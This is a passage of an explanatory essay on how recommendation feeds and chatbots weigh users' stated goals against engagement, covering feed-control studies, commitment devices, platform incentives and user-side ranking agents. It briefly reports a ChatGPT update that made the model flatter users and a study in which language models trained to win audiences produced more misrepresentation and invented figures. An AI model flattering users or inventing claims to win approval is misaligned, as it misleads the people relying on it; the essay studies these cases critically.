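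The experiment also shows that a model can give stated goals a particular weight even if no one set it. When agents had both kinds of information and the two pointed to different choices, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think the companies' different training methods may explain this.

### Teaching a feed by refusing

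People can also try to steer a feed by skipping what they don't want to see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worth the effort. It extends the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues. The thoughtful self decides whether to start each recommended item, and the impulsive self decides how long to spend on it. The algorithm is designed to maximise viewing time, and it infers what kind of user it has from which items they start.

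Suppose the app can offer our viewer a true-crime clip or a physics lecture. The crime clip would hold them for 20 minutes and is worth 9 to them. The lecture would hold them for 10 minutes and is worth 10. Most other users really prefer true crime, so the app starts with that. If the viewer refuses a crime clip, they reveal that they aren't like those users, and the app switches to lectures.

Refusing costs 9 now and gains 1 on every later recommendation. Whether it seems worthwhile depends on how far ahead the viewer looks. Suppose each recommendation counts γ (gamma) times as much to them as the one before it. The weights of all the recommendations then add up to 1/(1 − γ), which Shirali calls the effective horizon. Call it *H*. The first recommendation has a weight of 1, so the later ones have a combined weight of H − 1. The viewer's two options are worth:

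never refusing = 9 × H

refusing the first clip = 0 + 10 × (H − 1)

Refusing is better only if *H* is above 10, which means that each recommendation must count more than 90% as much as the one before. In general, the critical horizon is:

value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

A viewer who plans less far ahead accepts every crime clip, so the app never learns that they would rather have lectures. They get 270 units of value over 30 recommendations, but would have got 290 if they had refused just once.

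Now suppose the app adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it costs the viewer 0.5 in effort. They can now reveal what they want without giving up the whole clip. They still can't accept crime clips too readily, because each one earns the app twice as much viewing time as a lecture. The app will switch only if this viewer would start fewer than half of the crime clips it offered. If they press the button and start the first clip just under half the time, they get about 4.5 from it, minus 0.5 for the button:

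pressing the button = 4 + 10 × (H − 1)

This beats never refusing if *H* is above 6, so the button cuts the critical horizon from 10 to 6. The saving depends on how tempting the clips are:

| Value of the crime clip | Minutes it holds the viewer | Critical horizon without button | Critical horizon with button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 | 40 | 10 | 8.25 |
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 9.5 |

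The button helps least with the clips that hold the viewer longest, because the app earns so much from those clips that it keeps showing them unless the viewer refuses nearly all.

Shirali assumes that the viewer can commit to a strategy and that the algorithm has access to that strategy. In the model, the viewer's thoughtful self also decides whether to start each item, so nobody starts a clip on impulse. This makes the results optimistic for late-night viewing. Shirali also assumes that the viewer's goal stays the same only within a session, so the viewer may have to teach the app again the next night.

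### Testing YouTube's controls

YouTube has long had buttons like the one in Shirali's model. Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, which Ricks and McCrosky published in September 2022, tested them with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing it triggered one of YouTube's own controls, which the researchers assigned at random. They then measured how many recommendations similar to the rejected video each control prevented:

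| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even the best of YouTube's controls let through more than half of unwanted recommendations. One user rejected a video about what happened to a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week, and YouTube kept recommending similar medical horror stories for three months. Bonggolto reports in *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* that YouTube responded that the study didn't account for how its systems work.

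*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a second experiment with very different results. Automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion), and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested", the button that did worst in Mozilla's test, removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, but had no significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

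The two studies measured unwanted videos differently, but user behaviour may explain much of the disagreement. The automated accounts pressed the same button whenever the topic appeared and watched nothing more about it, while Mozilla's volunteers could reject a video and then watch a similar one. Liu and colleagues describe this as a possible flaw in Mozilla's design, and it is one if the aim is to measure the button's effect alone. But people who struggle with a feed often behave this way, so Mozilla's figures may be closer to what they would experience.

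In May 2026, YouTube began offering American users a custom feed that follows a written prompt, according to Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026). YouTube's help page gives the example "Help me unwind after work with guided meditations under 10 minutes."

This fixes part of what Mozilla complained about, because people can ask for what they want in advance instead of rejecting videos one by one. But the ordinary feed is still one tap away and doesn't have to follow the prompt. The example prompt also limits only the length of each video, not how long someone watches in total. People must keep their watch and search history on to use the feature, according to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*, and what they watch in the custom feed may influence their ordinary recommendations.

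### Why people don't keep to what they asked for

In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobhana Kalyanaraman, people tended to choose lowbrow films to watch that evening and highbrow ones for later dates. A viewer might ask on Sunday for physics lectures and then watch true crime on Thursday. This could happen for at least three reasons, and the viewing log would look the same in each case.

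The viewer may have asked for lectures because it sounded good. People can want to impress even software, or themselves. One Bonsai user, for example, felt it would be wrong to write down that they wanted less news of a conflict. One way to check that people mean a request is to ask them to give something up for it. Participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues were willing to forgo money to keep their time limits, which is more convincing evidence that they wanted the limits than a typed wish would be. Shirali's button works similarly, because people who don't care won't bother to press it.

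Or the viewer may have changed their mind. If they tried three lectures and found them dull, the feed should drop the request. YouTube deletes a custom prompt after 30 days without use. But people also stop using a feed when their resolve fails, so this rule could delete a request the viewer still endorses.

Finally, the viewer may still want the lectures, or an early night, but give in at eleven. A system that always follows the latest instruction handles this badly. RecBot, the shopping assistant that Tang and colleagues describe, replaces earlier preferences when a new command contradicts them. That suits a shopper who no longer wants short skirts, but on a video service the same rule would let a request for "just one more episode" cancel a bedtime that the viewer set at breakfast.

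Interviewing the viewer more carefully can't distinguish these cases in advance, because the viewer might sincerely give the same answer on Sunday in all three. Later evidence is more informative. A viewer who still wants to drop the rule at breakfast the next day has probably changed their mind, while one who only ever wants to drop it after eleven is probably giving in.

### Commitment devices and paternalism

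A commitment device is a way for people to restrict their own later choices, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. People want such devices, since most people in the phone experiment who could set binding time limits did so.

People can also choose the wrong commitment device. In an experiment in the Philippines, the economist Anett John offered people a savings account that required regular deposits and let each client set the penalty for missing one. More than half of those who signed up defaulted. They had misjudged how they would behave under the contract, so they paid a penalty for a commitment they didn't keep. A viewer who sets a nine o'clock cut-off in a moment of enthusiasm could make the same mistake.

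A strict lock also blocks people who have a good reason to continue. Suppose our viewer wants to keep watching after eleven on 20 nights a month. On 16 of those nights they would regret it and lose 3 units of value each time. On the other four they have the next day off and would gain 5 units each time. With no rule, the monthly total is −48 + 20 = −28. A lock that can't be opened brings it to zero. A ten-minute wait that stops them on 12 of the 16 bad nights and none of the good ones brings it to −12 + 20 = +8.

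With these numbers, and ignoring the annoyance of waiting, the wait is better than the lock if it prevents more than about 58% of the lapses. If it prevents only half, the total is −4 and the lock is better. The right strength therefore depends on how well a delay prevents lapses while still allowing changes made for good reasons, which probably varies a lot between people.

Critics may call such locks paternalistic, meaning that they interfere with people's choices for their own good. The viewer did ask for the lock, but at a quarter past eleven they are asking to have it removed, and it isn't obvious why the earlier request should win. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a woman who asks her doctor before childbirth to withhold anaesthetic, then asks for it during labour. She was calmer when she made the first request, but she didn't yet know how much labour would hurt.

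A reflective preference has to be both unhurried and informed, and someone who sets a rule in advance may have time to think but lack information they will have later. This is a good argument against locks that nobody can open, but a weaker one against a viewer's bedtime rule, because the viewer has been through many late nights and usually learns nothing new at eleven o'clock.

The charge is more serious when a company imposes a limit that nobody requested. Many people in the phone experiment didn't want to change their phone use, and a universal bedtime would restrict them too. Suggestions are milder than limits. Popowski and colleagues propose that a feed-building tool could offer "nutritious" options to people who might otherwise ask only for the equivalent of sweets. But people in their study readily adopted suggestions, so whoever writes the suggestions has some power over what people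 ask for. Xie and Qi prefer to tell people what is in their feed without recommending what should be there.

Leaving everything to the latest tap isn't neutral either, because it lets the tired viewer overrule the rested one every night, and the rested one can respond only by deleting the app. A fairer arrangement would let the viewer choose the rule and its strength, tighten it at any time, and loosen it only from the next morning. The time limits in the phone experiment worked much like this, with changes taking effect the next day. A trial week would let people find out if they had been too ambitious, as many of the savers in the Philippines had been. However, a viewer who can't watch true crime on one app at midnight may open another.

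## Who sets the weight on stated goals inside a company

Even if our viewer sets a sensible bedtime and means to keep it, the company that runs the app decides how much weight to give it relative to predicted viewing. Many people therefore think that which preferences AI serves depends on incentives rather than capability. On this view, a company that sells attention will use any improvement in AI to get more of it, while a company that makes money another way will use the same improvement differently.

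If the claim is right, a company whose source of income stays the same won't give stated goals more weight just because its models have improved, and companies with different sources of income will treat the same request differently. "Incentives" has to mean something fairly narrow here, such as revenue and the number of users. If the word covers everything that might influence a company, including its founders' consciences, no evidence could count against the claim.

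### How a company picks its weights

Managers rarely sit down and decide how much a viewer's bedtime should matter. The weight usually emerges from a series of tests. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe how this works, drawing on published evidence, leaked documents and a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms. They separate four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something:

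- The whole company has headline goals, such as revenue and the number of daily users.
- A team has goals for the next 6 to 12 months. The company checks them by comparing users who got the team's new features with a group that didn't.
- Each new feature has to pass an A/B test, typically lasting one or two weeks, that tracks measures such as clicks and views.
- The ranking formula adds up predictions, such as the chance that this user will click on this post.

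An engineer who wants to add a term for written requests works at the bottom level, but the term has to pass the launch test to reach users. It will pass if clicks and views don't fall, or if somebody senior cares enough about another measure to accept a drop in them.

Ideally, a company would find the weights that keep people coming back for years. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to do this. It would take many large, long experiments, and past data mix up the effects of the weights with differences between users. Companies therefore rely on quick measures, which puts signals whose benefits appear slowly at a disadvantage.

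A made-up example shows how much the length of a test can matter. Suppose an app loses 4% of its users every month. A new ranking that follows requests more closely cuts the monthly loss to 3%, but each remaining user also watches 3% less. After *n* months, total daily viewing as a multiple of what it would have been is:

0.97 × (0.97 / 0.96)ⁿ

The first 0.97 reflects a 3% cut in viewing per person, and the fraction reflects the slower loss of users. After two weeks, total viewing is 2.5% lower than under the old ranking, so the new ranking fails its launch test. Total viewing matches the old ranking's after about three months and is 10% higher after a year.

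Now suppose that users ask for bedtimes, and that following these requests cuts viewing per person by 20% but has the same effect on how many users leave. Viewing would still be 9% lower after a year and would take more than 21 months to break even. A patient company that sells advertising might follow requests about what to show, but it would have to look well beyond the 6 to 12 months over which it judges its teams to follow requests to show less.

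### Signals that cost engagement first and pay later

Something like the first half of that example has happened on real platforms. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran the experiment in reverse by removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The terms against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts had the largest effects. After a month, the group was more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else.

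Cunningham and colleagues conclude that giving weight to quality often raises long-term retention, so more people keep choosing to use the service. A standard launch test would probably have missed this benefit at both YouTube and Facebook. The evidence is selective, because the YouTube result comes from one of its executives and the Facebook results come from leaks and a journalist's book. Still, workshop participants from several companies held the same general view.

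A quality score doesn't capture a viewer's stated goal, though, because it is the same for every viewer. The true-crime series that keeps our viewer up may be excellent, and then a quality term wouldn't help them get to bed.

Surveys that ask about a single post, such as whether it was worth the user's time, come closer to stated preferences. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them in some way. Several reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was associated with better long-term retention, though other models weren't. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of this link. The predictions can also be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

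Surveying users does not let them set the weight on stated goals, because the company chooses the questions. Answers change a lot with the wording, and a company can try different wordings until an innocuous question gets answers that support a change it already wanted to make.

A company that wanted to go by users' satisfaction would still find it hard to measure. In 2018, Facebook made a large change to its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, and in one test the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. An internal document called measures of sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Detecting an effect half the size takes about four times as many people, so a test can easily detect a small loss of clicks but miss a small gain in satisfaction. The company then tends to act on the clicks,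 even if nobody there thinks they matter more.

Retention is a better guide than clicks to what people endorse on reflection, although habit can raise it too. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first and that retention later rose. Presumably viewers were glad to see less clickbait, but watch time also includes late-night viewing that they may later regret.

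Companies sometimes overrule their engagement measures. In 2021, Facebook stopped using the likelihood of comments or shares as a reason to promote political posts. Cunningham and colleagues list several reasons besides retention to care about quality, including advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and ethics. Most of these are also incentives, but not all of them encourage more viewing.

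### A feed that OpenAI designed around creativity

OpenAI's Sora app, which showed a feed of short AI-generated videos, started with a different aim. *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) explains that the company designed the ranking to favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling. Users could tell the algorithm in words what they were in the mood for, and parents could control continuous scrolling for their teenagers.

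The feed still drew on views, likes, comments and remixes, which are new versions people make of each other's videos. OpenAI didn't publish the weights in that document, so readers can't tell from it how much a request counted when it conflicted with predicted behaviour. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to capture the attention that short videos attract, and potentially the advertising money that follows.

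OpenAI closed its Sora app on 26 April 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* cited the company's need to focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the research team would work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable investments.

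The app had also lost popularity. According to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*, it passed a million downloads, reportedly faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 it was no longer among the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States.

None of the stated reasons for the closure concerns the steerable ranking, so the closure isn't evidence that people didn't want to steer the feed, or that a feed designed for creativity can't keep an audience. People may have tired of AI-generated video. Testing the steering would require comparing users who had it with similar users who didn't. The closure does show that a company may close a feed despite its favourable objective when the company has more profitable uses for the same computers.

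### What Meta lets people ask for

Meta sells advertising, and it often describes progress in its recommendations by how much time users spend. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that AI improvements raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025. Over the next year and a half, Meta gave users of all its main feeds a way to ask for what they want. The limits on these controls suggest which requests suit the company.

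Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced the version for Threads, its text-based social network, in February. A user writes a public post that begins with "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. At launch, each request lasted three days.

A three-day limit suits Meta's own examples, which include seeing more posts during a live basketball game and avoiding spoilers for a television show, but it doesn't suit a lasting goal. Someone who wanted to see less politics for a year would have to post the request publicly about 120 times. People may also be reluctant to post the requests that matter most to them, such as a request to see less about dieting.

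A commentator at Social Media Today suspects that Dear Algo is mainly valuable for reassuring people that they have some control, since most just want to open the app and see posts they'll probably like. The commentator offers no data, but the opinion is consistent with how rarely people use such tools.

Edits to Instagram's "Your Algorithm" page last longer, but Bell reported that in June 2026 the page couldn't handle a request for more posts from followed accounts. Later that month, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, showed several designs that would make the page easier to reach, such as pulling down on the home feed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, pointed out that these experiments didn't address some of users' biggest requests. Some of the most-liked replies to Mosseri called for a chronological feed that prioritised followed accounts, according to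 Khaleej Times' *Instagram is testing a new way to let you control your algorithm* (2026). Instagram already has such a feed, but people have to switch to it, and the default feed still relies heavily on recommendations.

This is some of the best evidence for the claim about incentives. The list of accounts a user follows is a stated preference. Instagram has stored it since the app began, and software can read it without a language model, so a lack of comprehension can't explain why the control left it out.

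Mosseri, Instagram's head, says that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). If he is right, recommendations may serve most people better than their own choice of accounts. But he made the argument while Australia was consulting on whether to force platforms to offer such a feed, so he had an interest in the outcome.

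Earlier experiments found smaller effects. In 2020, a roughly chronological feed cut people's time on Instagram by 10% over three months, and on Facebook by 20%. Mosseri may be using a different measure of engagement, or the effect may have grown as people's friends moved their personal posts to stories and private messages. A feed that shows only followed accounts, in date order, is an extreme version of what people asked for. Instagram could give followed accounts more weight and keep the rest of its ranking, and the figures for a chronological feed don't show how people would like that.

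In October 2026, Meta widened its controls by adding a chatbot to Facebook that lets people describe in their own words what they want in the main feed and in short videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). After someone marks a post as interesting or not, Facebook may also ask them why. Being asked should help people who wouldn't think of writing a request, for the same reason that the interviews in the previous section helped.

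In December, Instagram began letting teenagers in the United States opt out of its algorithm, but adults can't (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*). The change is part of Meta's settlement with state attorneys general, so it came from legal pressure rather than an A/B test or a better model.

The default matters more than whether a control exists. At most of the platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. If 2% of users write requests and the system gives those requests a weight of 1, the average weight across all users is 0.02.

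Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which Meta found that 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left it on when it was the default. A company can therefore set the weight on stated goals partly by choosing where to put a control and whether it is on by default. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold with such techniques, so Mosseri's plan to make the page easy to reach could matter more than a better model for interpreting requests.

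### How chatbots earn their money

Chatbots provide a better comparison between sources of income than feeds do, because their makers use several. Each rewards something that people might regret.

| Source of income | The company earns more when people | What people might regret |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts, priced per view | Stay longer and return more often | The extra time |
| Adverts, priced per click or purchase | Click or buy | The purchase |
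| Subscriptions | Keep renewing | Paying out of habit, or forgetting to cancel |
| Charges for usage | Run more tasks, or longer ones | Work they didn't need |

Under a flat subscription, each extra answer uses computing power but brings in no more money, so the company gains from customers who value the service enough to renew but don't use it much. With usage charges, the company gains from every extra task, but the customer sees the bill and has a reason to stop.

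In August 2025, before ChatGPT had adverts, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* stated that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That may often be right, though habit would raise the same figures.

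OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that an update earlier that year had made ChatGPT too agreeable, so that it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what would help. OpenAI withdrew the update and changed how it used feedback, to consider long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. Advertising can't have caused this failure, so a company that sells subscriptions can also widen the gap if it trains its model on a poor measure of what people want.

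In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT's free version and $8-a-month Go plan, and keep its more expensive plans ad-free. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that adverts would not influence answers, that it would not optimise for time spent, and that it would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

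By the end of August, adverts were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so that is about a dollar per user per year, while a Go subscriber in the United States pays $96. At that rate, OpenAI would gain far more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing them more adverts. But the advertising business was less than 200 days old, and the company planned to add formats and countries.

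Most ChatGPT ad campaigns now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* observes that charging per click ties revenue to users' engagement. This engagement differs from watch time because a conversation of any length earns nothing unless somebody clicks. A short conversation about running shoes might therefore earn more than a long one about a bereavement. This gives OpenAI an incentive to steer conversations towards things people can buy, so its promise that answers stay independent matters more here than its promise about time spent.

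Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has decided against adverts. *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without adverts would explore possible causes, such as stress or habits, while one with adverts would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic argues that even adverts kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. The company earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions.

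The argument is reasonable, but it also helps Anthropic distinguish its product from a competitor's. Subscriptions still give Anthropic a reason to want return visits, and a weaker reason to want long ones. The policy isn't permanent, since Anthropic says only that it would be open about its reasons if it had to reconsider. Altman once called adverts a "last resort", and OpenAI adopted them within a couple of years.

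Outsiders can't easily check these promises. They can see whether an advert has a label, but not which measures OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model update. It would help if OpenAI published experiments comparing people who see adverts with similar people who don't, on how long they stay, what they buy and whether they are glad of it later. OpenAI reports that its measures of trust and experience have remained strong as adverts have spread, but the announcement gives no figures.

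### What language models change for the company

The main argument against the claim about incentives is that companies couldn't serve most stated goals cheaply before language models existed. Mosseri makes this case in a June 2026 essay, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. Ranking systems have long grouped similar items, but only as numbers no person could read. Language models can now describe those groups in ordinary words, so people can see what the system has inferred they like and tell it what they actually want. He believes giving people this power is in Instagram's business interest.

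Meta's history fits his argument fairly well. The company depended on advertising before and after it introduced these controls, so the incentive claim's first prediction looks wrong, at least for requests about topics. In Meta's own experiment with one-tap feedback, described earlier, people disliked fewer posts when the ranking acted on what they said. Outside pressure may also have played a part, so the change can't be attributed to better language models alone.

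The second prediction doesn't do well either. Substack, a publishing platform that earns money when readers pay writers, announced new feed controls one day after the report of Facebook's chatbot. People can use them to see more or less video, mute keywords and favour longer writing. Substack's *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026) says the feed is meant to lead people to work they will stick with, and ideally pay for, rather than to maximise scrolling. Substack's source of income may well affect how it uses the controls, but a company that sells advertising offered something similar in the same week.

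The worked selection model shows how better comprehension could change a company's choice without any change in its incentives. Take the model's hostile case, where tempting options tend to be bad, with a thousand options to choose from. Ranking by behaviour alone gains the company some engagement compared with a random pick. Suppose the company will raise the weight on requests until it has given up a fixed share of that gain. The viewer then gets the following reflective value:

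| Share of engagement gain the company will give up | System misreads requests (error of 1) | System reads requests perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| 5% | −0.44 | −0.14 |
| 10% | −0.13 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.90 |

With a limit of 10%, better comprehension moves the feed from worse than a random pick to better than one. The company also chooses a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.44, because it loses less engagement at the same weight when the request is read more accurately.

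In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues suggested that an AI assistant might lead people to use controls more, since their needs are too varied for a fixed set of buttons. But they doubted whether people who seldom press a button would write whole sentences.

More capable AI can also lead a company to give stated goals less weight. By Mosseri's account, recommendations improved until most of the main feed came from accounts people had never decided to follow, and following "quietly stopped working" as a way to shape it. Instagram could still read the lists of accounts people followed as well as before, but the better its predictions became, the more engagement it would have lost by sticking to those lists.

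The same applies to our viewer's bedtime. An app could always use a clock to stop at eleven, without a language model. If better recommendations would keep the viewer watching longer after eleven, the company would lose more by stopping then.

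## Competition, agents that work for the user, and law

If the app's owner loses money by stopping at eleven, the pressure to stop may have to come from outside the company. A rival could offer the viewer a better evening, or the viewer could let software that works for them choose the videos. Lawmakers and courts could also make it more expensive for the company to keep people up.

### Creators competing for a place in the feed

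People who make videos already compete with each other, and the ranking determines what they compete on. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this contest. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming tricks, such as a misleading title. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so more cheaply. Viewers like quality and dislike tricks, and they skip any item that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform shows the most engaging item that the viewer would accept. In a simple version:

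value to the viewer = quality − tricks / t + α

engagement = quality + tricks

cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

Here *t* is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, α is the value of an item made with no effort, and γ, which is below 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their item.

Suppose there are two creators, *t* and α both equal 1, and tricks are free. Each creator adds tricks until the viewer is barely willing to watch. To add more tricks, a creator must also add quality, so the two rise together. The table gives the average for the item shown, once neither creator can gain by changing strategy.

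| Ranking | Quality | Tricks | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks half as costly as quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that viewers would do better with a random pick than with engagement ranking whenever they all have the same tolerance and would get some value from an item made with no effort. With two kinds of viewer, the random pick can be better or worse.

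They also prove that the average quality people see falls as tricks take more effort, so they suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, which would make tricks easier. But in the second row of the table, where tricks take effort, the viewer is slightly better off despite the lower quality, because creators use fewer tricks.

AI could also make quality cheaper to produce. If it halves the cost of quality while tricks stay free, the average quality of the item shown doubles to 1.33 under both engagement ranking and quality ranking. The viewer's value rises from 1.67 to 2.33 under quality ranking but stays at zero under engagement ranking, because creators add just enough tricks to offset the improvement.

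Zero here means no better than the viewer's best alternative. If a new rival app offered something worth 0.5, creators on the first app would have to leave viewers with at least 0.5 or lose them. Competition between platforms could therefore help even people who never switch. But this reasoning uses a model built on the assumption that viewers can judge an item perfectly before watching it, and a rival that also ranked by engagement might not offer much more.

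A platform might also gain from ranking by quality. If viewers differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, ranking by engagement can lead creators to target small groups and invest little in quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by quality can then produce more engagement overall. This can't happen in their model if all viewers are alike.

Their evidence from real posts is weak. In the Twitter data that Milli and colleagues collected, angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-based feed. That fits the prediction if anger is a trick and likes measure quality, but people may have liked the tweets for their anger.

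### Language models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models learn harmful tricks when their training rewards winning. They tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling electronics, writing campaign statements for real candidates, and posting about news articles. A model wrote competing messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages and the audience's comments.

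Each trained model then competed against its original version, and GPT-4o checked both versions' messages for harmful content.

| Task and model | Wins against original | Harm checked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaigns, Qwen | 53.0% | Figures not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
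| Campaigns, Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| News posts, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| News posts, Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language also rose, from 27% to 30% of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23% to 25% of Llama's. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose in both models' news posts but stayed below 2%. The only harm that became less common was invented figures in Llama's news posts.

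The abstract reports relative increases, which look larger than the absolute changes. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation, for example, is the change from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs the largest gain with a rise in harm from a different model or training method.

El and Zou instructed the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the article, but most harms still increased. In one post, a trained model reported 80 deaths from a bombing when the article said at least 78. The instructions may still have helped, but the experiment can't show how much because it had no comparison group without them.

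The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the simulated people's life stories with basic facts such as age and income, training still made the models win more often. On average, misrepresentation and populist language rose by nearly a fifth, but invented figures in campaign statements didn't change. Unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Real people chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over the original's 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. But they only read the pitches, so they couldn't be disappointed by a product. In a real market, customers can return goods and write bad reviews, which might hurt a seller that invents features. The experiment is therefore better evidence about competition for first impressions than about competition for repeat business.

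### When rivals can correct each other

Competition can also help people when companies' interests differ. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who consults several AI models, each of which favours one drug company's products. No model fully shares the doctor's goal of treating patients well, but the biases cancel out if every relevant company has a model.

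More generally, Collina and colleagues assume that the user's goals are close to a weighted mixture of the companies' goals. If the user is doing badly, at least one company must be doing badly too, and it could gain by offering the user something better. In one version, the user tries every AI, signs up with the one that serves them best, and provably does nearly as well as with an AI that fully shares their goals.

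This is less encouraging for feeds, because the companies' biases may all point the same way. If every app earns money from viewing time, any mixture of their goals will put extra weight on viewing time. Adding more such apps doesn't help, but adding a company that saves money when its subscribers watch less might. Users also have to judge which service is best for them, and someone choosing an app at half past ten may choose the most tempting one.

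*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users with different goals. It finds that, under a similar condition, every user can get this benefit if companies can commit to treating each user differently. In the earlier two-selves example, personalisation had the opposite effect because a single platform could use it to push each group to its limit.

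### Software that works for the viewer

If the viewer can put their own software between themselves and the feed, they don't have to wait for a better app. A browser extension can hide or reorder the posts that a platform has already loaded, as Alexandria does on X. An independent ranking service can replace the platform's ranking if the platform allows it. A personal assistant could go further and fetch three videos from several services, then stop there, so the viewer never opens a feed.

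Bluesky is the best working example of independent ranking. Anyone can run a feed for it. When a user opens that feed, the Bluesky app gets a list of posts from the feed's server and shows them in that order. This openness let the Bonsai researchers test feeds that people described in words.

One such feed, MySky, had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*. It gathers posts from several sources, including accounts the user follows and posts those accounts liked. It scores each post on predicted engagement and on constructive qualities such as reasoned argument and respect. Users can see why each post appeared and change the weights.

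By default, MySky weights the two scores equally. Few people change such settings, so its developers probably set the weights for most users, much as a platform does. The developers plan to add a language model that scores posts against a user's written description of their ideal feed.

Attie, which Bluesky introduced in March 2026, already lets users describe a feed in writing and uses Anthropic's Claude to write the code for it. Tech Times' *Bluesky Introduces Agentic AI 'Attie' That Delivers Custom Feeds Based on Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a feed of news about upcoming console games from accounts the user follows. At launch, Attie was in closed testing and its feeds worked only in its own app, though Bluesky planned to open them to other apps, according to Punto Informatico's *Attie di Bluesky*.

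### Access, terms and payment

How much a user's agent can help depends on which options it can see. A rough comparison uses the hostile case of the worked selection model, where tempting options tend to be bad, and assumes the agent judges reflective value perfectly. A browser extension can choose only from the 70 clips the platform ranks highest, about as many posts as Alexandria collects, while an independent service can choose from everything.

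| Who picks the clip | Value with 10,000 clips | Value with a million clips |
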